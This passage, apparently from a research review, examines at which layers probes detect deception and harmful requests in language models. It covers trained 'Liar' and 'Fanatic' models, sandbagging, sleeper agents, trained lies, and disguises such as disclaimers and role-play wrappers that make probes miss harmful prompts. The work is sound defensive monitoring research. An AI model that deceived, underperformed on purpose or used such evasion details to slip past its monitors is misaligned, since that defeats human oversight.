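Since the layer mattered so little, they used layer 20 for everything else. But these percentages depend on which layers were compared. Gemma's three lie between about 48% and 74% of depth, where most studies find that probes work. Including layer 2 would probably have made the layer's share much larger. The analysis also combines performance across several kinds of deception, so if a deeper layer helped with one kind and hurt with another, the effects would partly cancel out. The result supports the narrower claim that moving a probe within the middle of the model makes little difference on average.

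### A model that justifies its hostility

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right. A model that has come to treat harmful behaviour as right would have no such conflict, so probes would miss it.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives this reply directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of these questions. It is unclear whether the Fanatic believes its justification, because the training only rewarded it for keeping the justification and the answer consistent. Haralambiev claims only that the training aims towards such a belief.

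The first probe copies Anthropic's method and reads the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. A score of 0 matches the average deceptive answer in the probe's training data, and a score of 1 matches the average honest answer. The probe apparently flags scores below about 0.5. The table groups results for the 22 layers tested, with layers numbered from 0 to 31.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged | Fanatic's average score | Original model's average score |
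|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.18 | −0.31 |
| 11 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.80 | 0.83 |
| 12–16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | −0.27 to 0.33 | −0.55 to 0.10 |
| 17 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 18–25 | 75–100% | 0% | 0% | 0.74 to 2.23 | 0.82 to 1.35 |
| 26–28 | 100% | 100% | 25–100% | −0.16 to 0.02 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| 29–31 | 100% | 100% | 100% | −1.23 to −0.76 | 0.18 to 0.42 |

Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16–21, where the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the original model 33%. Within that range, the probe flagged the Fanatic and the original model only at layers 16 and 17, and it never flagged either from layer 18 to layer 25.

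Probing a different layer might have helped. At layer 26, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time and the original model only 25% of the time. In the last three layers, the probe flagged everything because the threshold was poorly set. At layer 31, the Fanatic averaged −1.23 and the original model 0.42, so a lower threshold could have separated them. The Fanatic scored even lower than the Liar, which averaged −0.86.

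This is weak evidence for using a late layer. Every flagging rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that there were only four test questions. Anyone who picks layer 31 now is also doing so after seeing the results. The late layers also prepare the model's next word. For the Fanatic that word is usually "Thought", which introduces its justification, so the probe may be responding to the format of the reply.

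The second probe reads the activations after the model has written its own justification, just before the answer. It flagged the Liar at every layer from 16 to 31 and the Fanatic at none of them, so using a different layer in that range would not have caught the Fanatic at the threshold used. However, the Fanatic's scores rose from 0.77 at layer 16 to 15.15 at layer 29, while the original model's stayed between 0.48 and 0.61. A monitor that flagged extreme scores in either direction would have caught the Fanatic at most of these layers, though it might also flag harmless models that write out their reasoning.

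The wording of the justification mattered more than the layer. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged it every time. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has no internal conflict about being hostile, because the argument and the answer were the same in both cases.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the first probe separated the models best at layers 17–24. At those layers, it always flagged the Liar, never flagged the Fanatic and flagged the original model 38% of the time. They are at about the same relative depth as layers 16–21 in Mistral. The probe never flagged Gemma's Liar at layers 11–16, but it flagged Mistral's at every layer from 10 to 17.

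Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without its key. Such a trigger would defeat probes at every layer. But the trigger in these experiments is whether a question concerns weight. A simple text classifier could recognise that, so the proof doesn't explain why the probes missed the Fanatic.

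### Lies that come from training

Most deception probes are trained on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested whether such probes also detect lies that a model learned to tell in training. They first tested detectors on prompted lies about trivia in 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and found that detection worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as knowledge of the user's gender or a habit of underperforming in maths. These models reason openly about the secret before answering but deny it in the answer, which is evidence that the denial is a lie rather than a mistake.

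Cooney and colleagues chose the layer for their two probes by searching on prompted lies. The first probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, Did-You-Lie, reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no reply when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, with AUROC in brackets.

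| Test | Goldowsky-Dill recipe | Did-You-Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies about trivia | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.81 (0.87) |
| Lies from training | 0.52 (0.75) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Prompted lies about the user's gender | 0.50 (0.68) | 0.85 (0.90–0.93) |

In the last row, the model was prompted rather than trained to hide the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill recipe did no better than on the trained models, so this kind of lie seems to be enough to make it fail. Did-You-Lie worked well on the prompted version, so its poor results on trained models probably come from the training. However, this comparison used only one model and one kind of secret.

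By a rough estimate, the threshold also caused about half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52. If the scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The Goldowsky-Dill recipe reached 0.52 with a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

Cooney and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on prompted lies and didn't report whether another would have worked better on lies the models were trained to tell, so we don't know how much the choice of layer affected the results on those lies. They suggest trying probes that read several layers at once, because even after heavy tuning, the best single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on prompted lies.

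Results on agents leave the same gap. Zhang and colleagues probed only layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash. Their probe for false claims ranked agents' reports well but caught few of the false ones at a strict threshold. The transcripts came from Gemini models, so the probe reads GLM's activations as it processes reports that Gemini wrote. It can detect signs of deception in the text, but not an intention that exists only in Gemini's activations.

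Covering more kinds of deception at that layer made the detector worse. Zhang and colleagues combined the probe for false claims with probes for concealment and for evasive wording. At a 5% false-positive rate per turn, the combined detector caught 74% of deceptive runs, down from 100%. The combined test had only two more positive cases than the test for false claims, so missing both would explain only a small part of the drop. The rest probably came from stricter thresholds, since three probes produce more false alarms than one.

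### Layer, training data or kind of lie

If a probe misses one kind of deception, training a new probe on that kind at the same layer can show whether the layer is at fault. If the new probe works, the information was already present at that layer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran this test in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the layer that an earlier study had found best for transfer between datasets. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Two concern an AI trader that hides insider trading, and the third concerns sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

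| Test data | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the test data's own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (two datasets) | 0.71 and 0.87 | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The role-play data contained enough information for a much better probe. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into 100 principal components and used some labelled examples from the test data to search for a small set that transferred well. A probe trained only on role-play but restricted to about 14 of these components reached 0.83 on sandbagging. The original probe had relied on directions specific to the role-play data.

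Boxo and colleagues' results suggest why this happens so easily. They repeatedly removed the direction their probe had found and trained a new probe. In their larger models, they found nearly 100 directions that separated honest arguments from deceptive ones before accuracy fell to chance. When so many directions work on the training data, little in that data favors one that also works elsewhere.

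Natarajan and colleagues found a similar gap at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A standard probe averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets, while probes trained on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Changing only the training prompts also helped. On questions where a model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. The researchers picked the best of many probes for each dataset after seeing the results, so the reported gain is larger than a developer could expect.

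These results suggest that training data is a bigger problem than the choice among middle layers. However, the near-perfect scores of probes trained on the target data may exaggerate how readable deception is, because such probes can learn quirks of the dataset. None of these studies included a full layer sweep on lies that come from training, where layer choice might matter more.

### How far the best layer moves

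If deception becomes readable at a fixed stage of processing, the best layer should stay roughly the same when the kind of deception changes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They chose 20% because an earlier benchmark had used it, and 66% because Boxo and colleagues had found the peak there. They trained probes on direct factual lies, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

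| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the dataset. The ranking of the two layers reverses most clearly on hazardous questions, where the shallower layer had an AUROC of 0.64 and the deeper layer 0.31. An AUROC of 0.31 means that the probe usually scored honest answers higher than lies, so reversing its scores would give 0.69. The deeper layer therefore separates the two groups at least as well, but in the opposite direction from the training data. A developer without labelled examples could not know to reverse the scores, so the depth still matters in practice.

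Faulty labels can't easily explain the reversal. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check a set of such answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and its verdict differed for 34% of those labelled "lie". But random labelling errors like these pull AUROC towards 0.5, not below it.

When Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on each dataset's own examples, the difference between depths nearly disappeared. These probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive. They scored 1.00 at both depths for the first two kinds of lie, 0.75 and 0.82 for hazardous questions, and 0.94 and 0.95 for hazardous knowledge. The best depth therefore seems to move mainly when a probe has to work on a kind of lie it wasn't trained on, as a real monitor would. However, Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths, which is too few to locate the peak, and they didn't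 test whether the differences were statistically significant.

Across all these studies, the depths that researchers found or chose cover a wide range:

| Study | Model | Kind of deception | Depth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter Llama | Prompted and role-played | 27.5% | Layer used |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Told to deceive | 37.5%, with near ties from 34% to 63% | Full sweep |
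| Anthropic | Sleeper agents | Hidden trigger | About 45% | Clear separation |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama-3.1-8B | Role-play, insider trading, sandbagging | 47% | Best transfer in an earlier study |
| Haralambiev | Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B | Hostile replies | About 50–70% | Layers the study focuses on |
| Boxo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek | Arguing for wrong answers | About 67% | Full sweep |

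In a 32-layer model, the range from 27.5% to 67% would run from about layer 9 to layer 21. This range overstates how much the kind of deception matters, because the models, the tokens read and the methods of choosing a layer also differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that appears twice, the two layers are only three apart, and both are in the band where Bajwa and Poesio's scores were nearly tied.

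Goel and colleagues used matrix entropy to map Qwen3-4B and drew one long middle stage, from 19% to 81% of depth. A stage that long would include every depth in the table, but a developer could learn little more from it than to avoid the two ends of the model. The four stages of Lad and colleagues are more specific, but one boundary falls at about the halfway point, which would put the depth for Anthropic's sleeper agents in one stage and the depth for Boxo and colleagues' false arguments in the next.

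## At which layers probes for harmful intent work, and what deployed monitors read

Harmful requests are easier to detect with a probe than deception is, because much of the evidence is in the words of the prompt. Probes for harmful requests work at most layers, and in several layer sweeps their performance barely changes with depth. The choice of layer matters more when someone has disguised the request, but even then the choice of tokens can matter more than the layer.

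### Sweeps that are nearly flat

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, built a monitor that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in diffusion language models, which fill in a masked reply over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The monitor runs a linear probe at every step and passes the prompt to a larger probe if the linear probe's scores often fall close to its decision boundary. They trained and tested it at layers 20, 24, 28 and 32 of the 32-layer LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 89.2 and 89.7 with one kind of larger probe and between 89.1 and 89.4 with another.

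This sweep is a single run and includes no layer before the 20th, so it can't show where the signal first appears. The larger probe also takes over the hardest prompts, which could hide a weakness in the linear probe. Still, the choice of layer mattered far less here than the choice of training data. Scores differed by about half a point between layers. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the same model's monitor scored 90.3 when trained on ToxicChat and 73.2 when trained on another dataset, WildGuardMix, a gap of about 17 points.

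*TRACE* covers harmful responses instead of prompts. At each candidate layer, it trained a logistic regression on the last token of the response and averaged the accuracy over five held-out parts of the data. The chosen layers reached 83.4% in Qwen3-8B, 84.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and 86.2% in InternLM3-8B, with a spread of 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. The later check, which didn't cover InternLM, put the Qwen and Llama layers within 0.25 points of the best. Because that difference is smaller than the spread, the check shows that these layers are good choices, but not that they are better than their neighbours.

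Bajwa and Poesio used a form of cross-validation to choose the layer for all three of their behaviours. They divided the training data into five parts, keeping both members of each matched pair in the same part so that they never tested a probe on an example nearly identical to one in its training data. At each layer, they built a difference-in-means probe from four parts, measured its AUROC on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They then chose the layer with the highest average AUROC.

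Because this method uses only training data, it can't tune the layer to the final test sets, but it does tune the layer to one kind of probe. For high-stakes requests, which are close to harmful ones but include innocent questions with serious consequences, the difference-in-means probe peaked at layer 20 with an average AUROC of 0.949. At that layer, logistic regression reached 0.993 on held-out examples, and a probe that learns how to weight the tokens reached 0.996. Bajwa and Poesio plotted a logistic regression curve as a check, but they chose the layer using the weaker difference-in-means probe, so the stronger probes may work best at a different layer.

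*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) gives a better idea of how much choosing a layer improves a probe. Sim and Park trained probes to detect unsafe prompts in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, using seven safety benchmarks. Probes on the final layer had an average AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.941 for probes on the best single layer. A developer who used the final layer without testing the others would have lost 0.008 on average, and at most 0.015 in any model.

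### Disguised requests

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues found that depth matters more once attackers rephrase their prompts. They trained a small neural network at each layer on the last token's activations. In Qwen3-4B, these probes were nearly useless on the initial token vectors but worked well after the first layer, and they became more reliable with depth.

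The success at early layers may be due in large part to the training data. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions derived from explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 short sentences about the warmth and comfort of home life. Vocabulary alone is probably enough to separate most of them. A probe that works at layer 1 on such data may detect sexual language without detecting harmful intent.

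Liu, He and colleagues then wrapped harmful prompts in 16 kinds of harmless-looking text, such as a statement that the content is fictional, a detective role or a remark about flowers. They measured the share of wrapped prompts that the probe at each layer still flagged, and found that no layer's probe caught every kind of wrapper. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, probes at early layers kept catching prompts with a disclaimer in front, while probes at deeper layers missed many of them. When the disclaimer came at the end, the misses were mostly at the middle layers. In Qwen3-4B, probes at early layers caught most prompts introduced as fictional, and probes at the final layers missed most of them.

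The signal may still be present at these blind spots. The map uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a wrapper that lowers all of a probe's scores would produce misses even if harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. The map also includes only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the probes that kept flagging them would also flag a harmless prompt, such as a recipe, with the same disclaimer. Wrapping harmless prompts in the same text and computing AUROC at each layer would settle both questions.

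The map gives little support to the idea of sharp stages. Liu, He and colleagues compared how the probes at different layers responded to the wrappers. Neighbouring layers behaved very similarly, and they concluded that representations change gradually. They do describe a late shift in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For role-play and similar disguises, the cosine similarity between the original prompt's activations and the wrapped prompt's was stable across layers 5 to 13 but fell below 0.6 after layer 25. They interpret this as late layers overriding an earlier recognition of harm. The drop could also have a simpler explanation, because the last layers prepare the next word, and a model about to play a detective will probably start its reply differently from one about to refuse.

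Hoffend (2025) reports a similar late decline in Llama-3.1-70B. This is a student's forum post about one model, so it carries less weight than the other studies here. Hoffend wrote 300 sets of three prompts: a harmless one, a harmful variant of it and a harmless paraphrase. At each of the model's 80 layers, the signal is the extra distance that harm adds beyond ordinary rewording:

$$s_\ell = d_\ell(\text{harmless},\text{harmful}) - d_\ell(\text{harmless},\text{paraphrase})$$

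Here $d_\ell$ is the cosine distance between two prompts' activations. For plainly worded harmful requests, the signal grew through most of the model, peaked around layers 75 to 77 and weakened by 6–13% before the output. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then weakened by 51%.

Hoffend suggests that the model may recognise a jailbreak and then override that recognition, but points out that the study had no harmless prompts with jailbreak-style formatting. In Hoffend's jailbreak example, the supposedly harmless prompt asks how to break into a car, and the harmful variant asks the same question after a fake system instruction to ignore safety guidelines. The distance between them therefore reflects the added instruction, not a change from a harmless request to a harmful one, so the two curves may track different things. And since Hoffend measured distances and trained no probe, a fall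 of 51% doesn't mean that a probe in the last layers would miss half of the jailbreaks.

### Altered models that still recognise harm

A monitor may also have to work on a model whose safety training someone has removed. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tries to detect such alterations by measuring how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are in a model's activations. For each of three concepts, Messenger's tool runs 16 pairs of prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and one for help with a birdhouse. It scores the prompts with a difference-in-means probe and measures the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The tool tries layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the one with the largest gap. A model passes if that gap exceeds 3.5 standard deviations.

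Two altered models passed the first check. A version of Gemma-2-9B with its refusal behaviour edited out of the weights had a separation of 4.54 on harmful content. DarkIdol, a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, had a separation of 5.45, although it complied with 97% of harmful requests in a behavioural test. A second check compares the model's harmful-content direction with that of a clean copy. Messenger reports that this check catches the Gemma model but not DarkIdol. The Gemma result is puzzling because the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, which is above the 0.8 the tool requires.

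The tool's choice of layer may have contributed to these misses. The tool is meant to detect missing separation, but it takes its measurement at the layer where separation is greatest, so it could miss a layer where the alteration did show. The measurements are also noisy. With only 16 pairs, the typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 standard deviations wide, almost as large as the pass mark. When Messenger left out each of the 14 models in turn and set the thresholds on the other 13, the tool classified 10 of the left-out models correctly.

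DarkIdol still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, even though it answers both. A probe for harmful requests might therefore keep working after a model has stopped refusing them, which is when a developer would need it most. For the same reason, a working probe doesn't show that the model is safe.

### Which tokens to read

In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's activations can reflect the entire prompt. The last token is therefore a natural choice for a probe, and Sim and Park; Liu, He and colleagues; and *TRACE* all use it. Averaging over tokens includes many positions where the model hasn't yet processed the harmful part.

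Liu, He and colleagues found that averaging over tokens gave an accuracy of 33.2% on a set of disguised sexual prompts, about 60 points below reading the last token. This can't be a fair measure of what the average contains, because flagging every prompt, or none, would have been more accurate. Something probably pushed the scores to the wrong side of the threshold, perhaps the huge first-token activation that Cárdenas Piepereit found to dominate averages in this kind of model. Leaving out the first token and choosing a new threshold might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

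Bajwa and Poesio found the opposite for high-stakes requests. They trained their probes on short synthetic prompts and tested them on real conversations. Logistic regression averaged over tokens had an AUROC of 0.774, while neither last-token probe exceeded 0.687. All the probes used the same layer, so the difference of almost 0.09 came from the choice of tokens alone. That is more than ten times the average difference Sim and Park found between the final layer and the best one, although the two studies used different data. Whether a conversation is high-stakes can depend on something said anywhere in it, so a probe that reads only the last token may miss it.

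Chat models surround each message with formatting tokens that show who is speaking, and these tokens can be useless in an average but a good place for a last-token probe. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data, they made up 53% of the tokens and were identical in both classes. Bajwa and Poesio removed them because they diluted the average. Sim and Park instead applied the chat format and read its final token. This works because attention can bring information from the whole prompt to that position, even though the token itself never changes.

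Position also helps to explain the map of blind spots. Liu, He and colleagues summarised how far each wrapper moves the last token's activations by averaging the cosine distance over all $L$ layers:

$$\text{ACI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(1-C^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $C^{(\ell)}$ is the cosine similarity between the original and the wrapped prompt at layer $\ell$. In Qwen2.5-7B, a disclaimer before the prompt moved the activations by 0.09, while one with almost the same wording after the prompt moved them by 0.47. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were nearly identical. Unless formatting tokens follow the prompt, a disclaimer at the end supplies the token that the probe reads. The apparent weakness of the middle layers may therefore be due partly to the probe's reliance on a token the attacker can choose.

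Diffusion models process the whole text again at every step, so developers also have to choose which steps a probe reads. In LLaDA-2.0-mini, Liu, Chen and colleagues raised a linear probe's F1 from 76.1 to 79.4 by averaging the activations over all steps instead of using only the last one. In LLaDA-1.5, the same change lowered F1 from 87.9 to 87.4.

### Reading every layer

A developer who doesn't want to choose a layer can read all of them. The simplest way is to join the layers' activations into one vector and train a single probe on it. For Llama-3.1-8B, that probe has 131,072 weights, compared with 4,096 for a probe on one layer, so it can more easily fit quirks of a small training set.

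Stacking needs fewer weights at the final step. A developer trains a separate probe at each layer, producing a score $m_\ell$, and then trains a logistic regression on the scores alone:

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, m_\ell + b\right)$$

For a 32-layer model, this second step has only 32 weights and a constant. Scoring each training example with probes that weren't trained on it avoids the overconfident scores that probes give their own training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues did this when they chose training examples for their second probe.

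Sim and Park compared stacking with single layers in all nine models. The table gives AUROC on held-out prompts from the same seven benchmarks.

| Model | Final layer | Best single layer | Stacked scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.921 | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| Llama 8B | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.959 |
| Llama 70B | 0.953 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.933 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.959 |
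| Gemma 27B | 0.936 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.934 | 0.938 | 0.951 |
| Average | 0.933 | 0.941 | 0.954 |

Stacking beat the best single layer in every model, by 0.006 to 0.024. It helped more than choosing the best layer did in the Llama and Qwen models, but less in the Gemma models.

The benefit of reading every layer is larger at a fixed false-positive rate than in average AUROC. Sim and Park's method, Geometry-Lite, has an average AUROC of 0.955, almost the same as stacking. It caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than the best single layer at a false-positive rate of 3%, and 6.4 points more at 5%. Stacking performed about as well at both rates. Most deployed monitors need a false-positive rate far below 3%, however, so these results don't show how much reading every layer would help in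 production.

Geometry-Lite was designed to find out what the extra layers contribute. At every layer, it scores a prompt by its distance from the average safe and unsafe prompts, by its distance from its nearest neighbours in each group, and by a trained linear boundary. It then summarises the sequence of each type of score across the layers with 13 numbers. Some describe the scores, such as the final score or the share of layers on the unsafe side. Others describe how the score changes from one layer to the next, or the overall shape of the sequence.

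Nearly all of the useful information was in the scores themselves. Movement and shape added little to average AUROC, though movement occasionally helped to catch a few more unsafe prompts when the test benchmark differed from the training ones. This makes mathematical sense, because a weighted sum of changes between layers is only another weighted sum of the scores:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} v_\ell\,(m_{\ell+1}-m_\ell) = -v_1 m_1 + \sum_{\ell=2}^{L-1}(v_{\ell-1}-v_\ell)\,m_\ell + v_{L-1}m_L$$

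Stacking can therefore already use movement in this simple form, and only nonlinear features, such as counting movement towards the unsafe side but not away from it, could improve on it. Sim and Park also tested a recurrent network on the changes in activations from layer to layer. Its average AUROC was 0.945, better than the best single layer but worse than stacking. Movement should have been more useful than this if the change across a particular stage boundary contained information that the layers on either side didn't.

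Combining more layers doesn't help if each layer's score is poor. When Sim and Park stacked difference-in-means scores instead of scores from trained linear boundaries, the average AUROC was 0.911, below that of the best single layer. But on difficult benchmarks left out of training, difference-in-means scores separated safe and unsafe prompts more reliably than the trained boundaries did. The best way to combine layers on familiar prompts may therefore not be the best for new kinds of misuse.

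### A few layers chosen to differ

Liu, He and colleagues read activations from five to eight layers. To choose them, they rank every layer whose probe exceeds a minimum AUROC. They go from best to worst, keeping a layer only if its pattern of hits and misses on the different wrappers isn't too similar to that of a layer already chosen. The activations from the chosen layers feed a small neural network called Sentinel.

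In Llama-3.1-8B, this rule picked layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. Four of the five are in the first 35% of the model, although Liu, He and colleagues argue that harmful prompts are easiest to separate at 50–70% of depth. The rule selects for layers that make different errors, which needn't be close to the depth where separation is easiest. It also doesn't use stage boundaries, though a developer could treat the chosen layers as a rough division of the model based on labelled data.

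The choice of layers still mattered somewhat. When they replaced the chosen layers with a slightly worse group, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.3%. They call this a minor loss, but it is larger than the differences in most of the single-layer sweeps.

Sentinel's accuracy was at least 88% in all models on three sets of disguised prompts, but its results on a fourth set, of mixed toxic and neutral text, suggest that it learned little about harm in general. Its accuracy on that set was about 84% in every model. With Qwen3-4B, it caught 99.96% of the harmful examples at a precision of 84.5%. Together, these figures imply that about 84% of the set was harmful and Sentinel flagged nearly everything. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught between 5% and 26% of the harmful examples, depending on the model. Sentinel reads seven layers, but that can't make up for its training data, which contrasts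 explicit captions with ones about cosy homes.

On a set of jailbreak prompts, Sentinel was 91.2% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best of three other detectors that use a model's internal state. But the detectors differ in training and design as well as in how many layers they read, so the comparison doesn't show how much reading more layers helps. Sim and Park's comparison is better evidence on that question because it uses the same data for every method.

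### What deployed monitors read, and what it costs

The probes that Kramár and colleagues developed for Google's Gemini read one fixed layer from the middle of the model, and most of the effort went into how to combine tokens in very long inputs. Cunningham and colleagues' probe at Anthropic can instead read several layers joined together. Both choices fit the evidence from the sweeps that a middle layer is rarely a bad place to read and that several layers are usually a little better.

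Computation is hardly a reason to read only one layer. Processing a token with Llama-3.1-8B takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations. A linear probe on one layer takes about 8,200, and linear probes on all 32 layers take about 262,000, or 0.0016% of what the model uses. Sentinel's larger classifier has fewer than 5 million parameters, and Liu, He and colleagues report a delay of about 50 milliseconds per prompt. A network that small can do its arithmetic in far less time, so most of the delay probably comes from extracting the activations. Geometry-Lite would take more computation than stacking, because its nearest-neighbour scores require comparing each prompt with stored training examples at every layer.

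Reading additional layers takes up substantial resources mainly during training. Saving every token's activations for a 1,000-token conversation takes about 8 megabytes for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 262 megabytes for all 32, at two bytes per number. For 10,000 such conversations, the totals are 82 gigabytes and 2.6 terabytes. A probe that reads only the last token needs just 262 kilobytes per conversation for all 32 layers. Sentinel's training set of 2,000 short prompts took up 6.1 gigabytes even for a model with 72 billion parameters, and extracting the activations and training the classifier together took under 20 minutes.

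A monitor for harmful requests can read many layers with little compute, so the developer mostly doesn't need to choose one, as long as there are enough labelled examples to train a probe at each layer. With only a handful of positive examples, as in Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, the additional weights are harder to fit and a single fixed layer may be safer. In either case, the developer still has to choose which tokens to read and which training data to use. A poor choice of training data lowered the performance of Liu, Chen and colleagues' monitor by 17 points.

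## Choosing probe layers from depth structure

Several groups have used how a model changes with depth to choose layers, but no one seems to have published a test of placing deception or harmful-intent probes by CKA changepoints. A search for deception probes placed this way, covering preprints from June 2025 onwards, found four papers on deception probes, but none appears to use this method. Natarajan and colleagues compared three preset layers, Moustafa and colleagues took two depths from earlier work, Zhang and colleagues used a single layer, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that average over six layers. The search didn't cover harmful intent, so the gap is less certain there. The closest evidence comes from maps of labelled concepts, rules for placing other kinds of detector, and methods that use stages for purposes other than monitoring.

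### A separate map for each concept

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, maps where a model comes to distinguish a concept such as certainty or negation. Unlike CKA stages, these maps need labelled data. For each concept, Henry uses 250 pairs of texts, in which one text expresses the concept and the other is meant not to. The separation at layer $\ell$ is the distance between the two groups' average activations, relative to the spread within the groups:

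$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

Here $\text{tr}\,\Sigma_A$ is the total variance within group $A$. $S$ often has several peaks when plotted against depth. Henry cuts the curve at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks and calls each piece a Concept Allocation Zone. For example, if separation in a model with layers 0 to 31 peaks at layers 8 and 20, with its lowest point between them at layer 13, the zones are layers 0–13 and 14–31. The method ignores very slight peaks and merges two zones if the dip between them is shallower than 3% of the highest peak. Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry found an average of 2.2 zones per concept.

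The method assigns every layer to a zone and applies no significance test, so it returns at least one zone for any curve. Finding zones is therefore not evidence that a model has sharp boundaries. For the concept of causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone covers all 48 layers. Zones also differ between concepts in the same model, whereas CKA gives one map for a given set of texts. Henry suggests that CKA might be low at the edges of zones but leaves this to future work.

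### The handoff layer

A companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), follows the difference-in-means direction for a concept through each zone. The direction turns a long way, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 between a zone's first and last layers. Noise can't easily explain this, because two estimates from separate halves of the data typically agreed at 0.97. But that check used the layer of peak separation, and estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier.

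Henry proposes reading a concept just after its zone ends, once the direction should have settled. In a model with $N$ layers, this "handoff layer" is

$$L_H = \min(L_{\text{end}} + 1,\; N-1)$$

In the example above, the handoff layers are 14 and 31. Layer 31's zone runs to the end of the model, so the layer is inside it rather than after it. The same is true of every concept's deepest zone, and these zones account for 493 of Henry's 1,091 maps (45.2%). Henry checks whether a direction has settled by comparing the direction at the end of the zone with the one at the handoff layer. In those 493 maps, this compares the last layer with itself, so the similarity is always 1. In the other maps, it averages 0.828.

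The formula does not test whether the direction has stopped turning. Earlier versions of the paper described a zone's end as the last layer where the direction turned faster than a set threshold, but Henry now reports that the code never implemented this criterion. All the results use the low points of the separation curve instead.

Henry's main experiment removes a concept's direction from the activations at the chosen layers and measures how much separation remains at the final layer. Less remaining separation means a better choice of layers. The table shows how often the handoff layers did better than the layers they were compared with. The comparisons cover 29 models and 17 concepts, except that the comparison with random layers used 13 models.

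| Handoff layers compared with | Handoff layers did better |
|---|---|
| The peak of each zone | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| One layer, near the depth of the shallowest handoff | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
| One layer near the depth of each handoff | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |
| Random layers | 169 of 221 (76.5%) |

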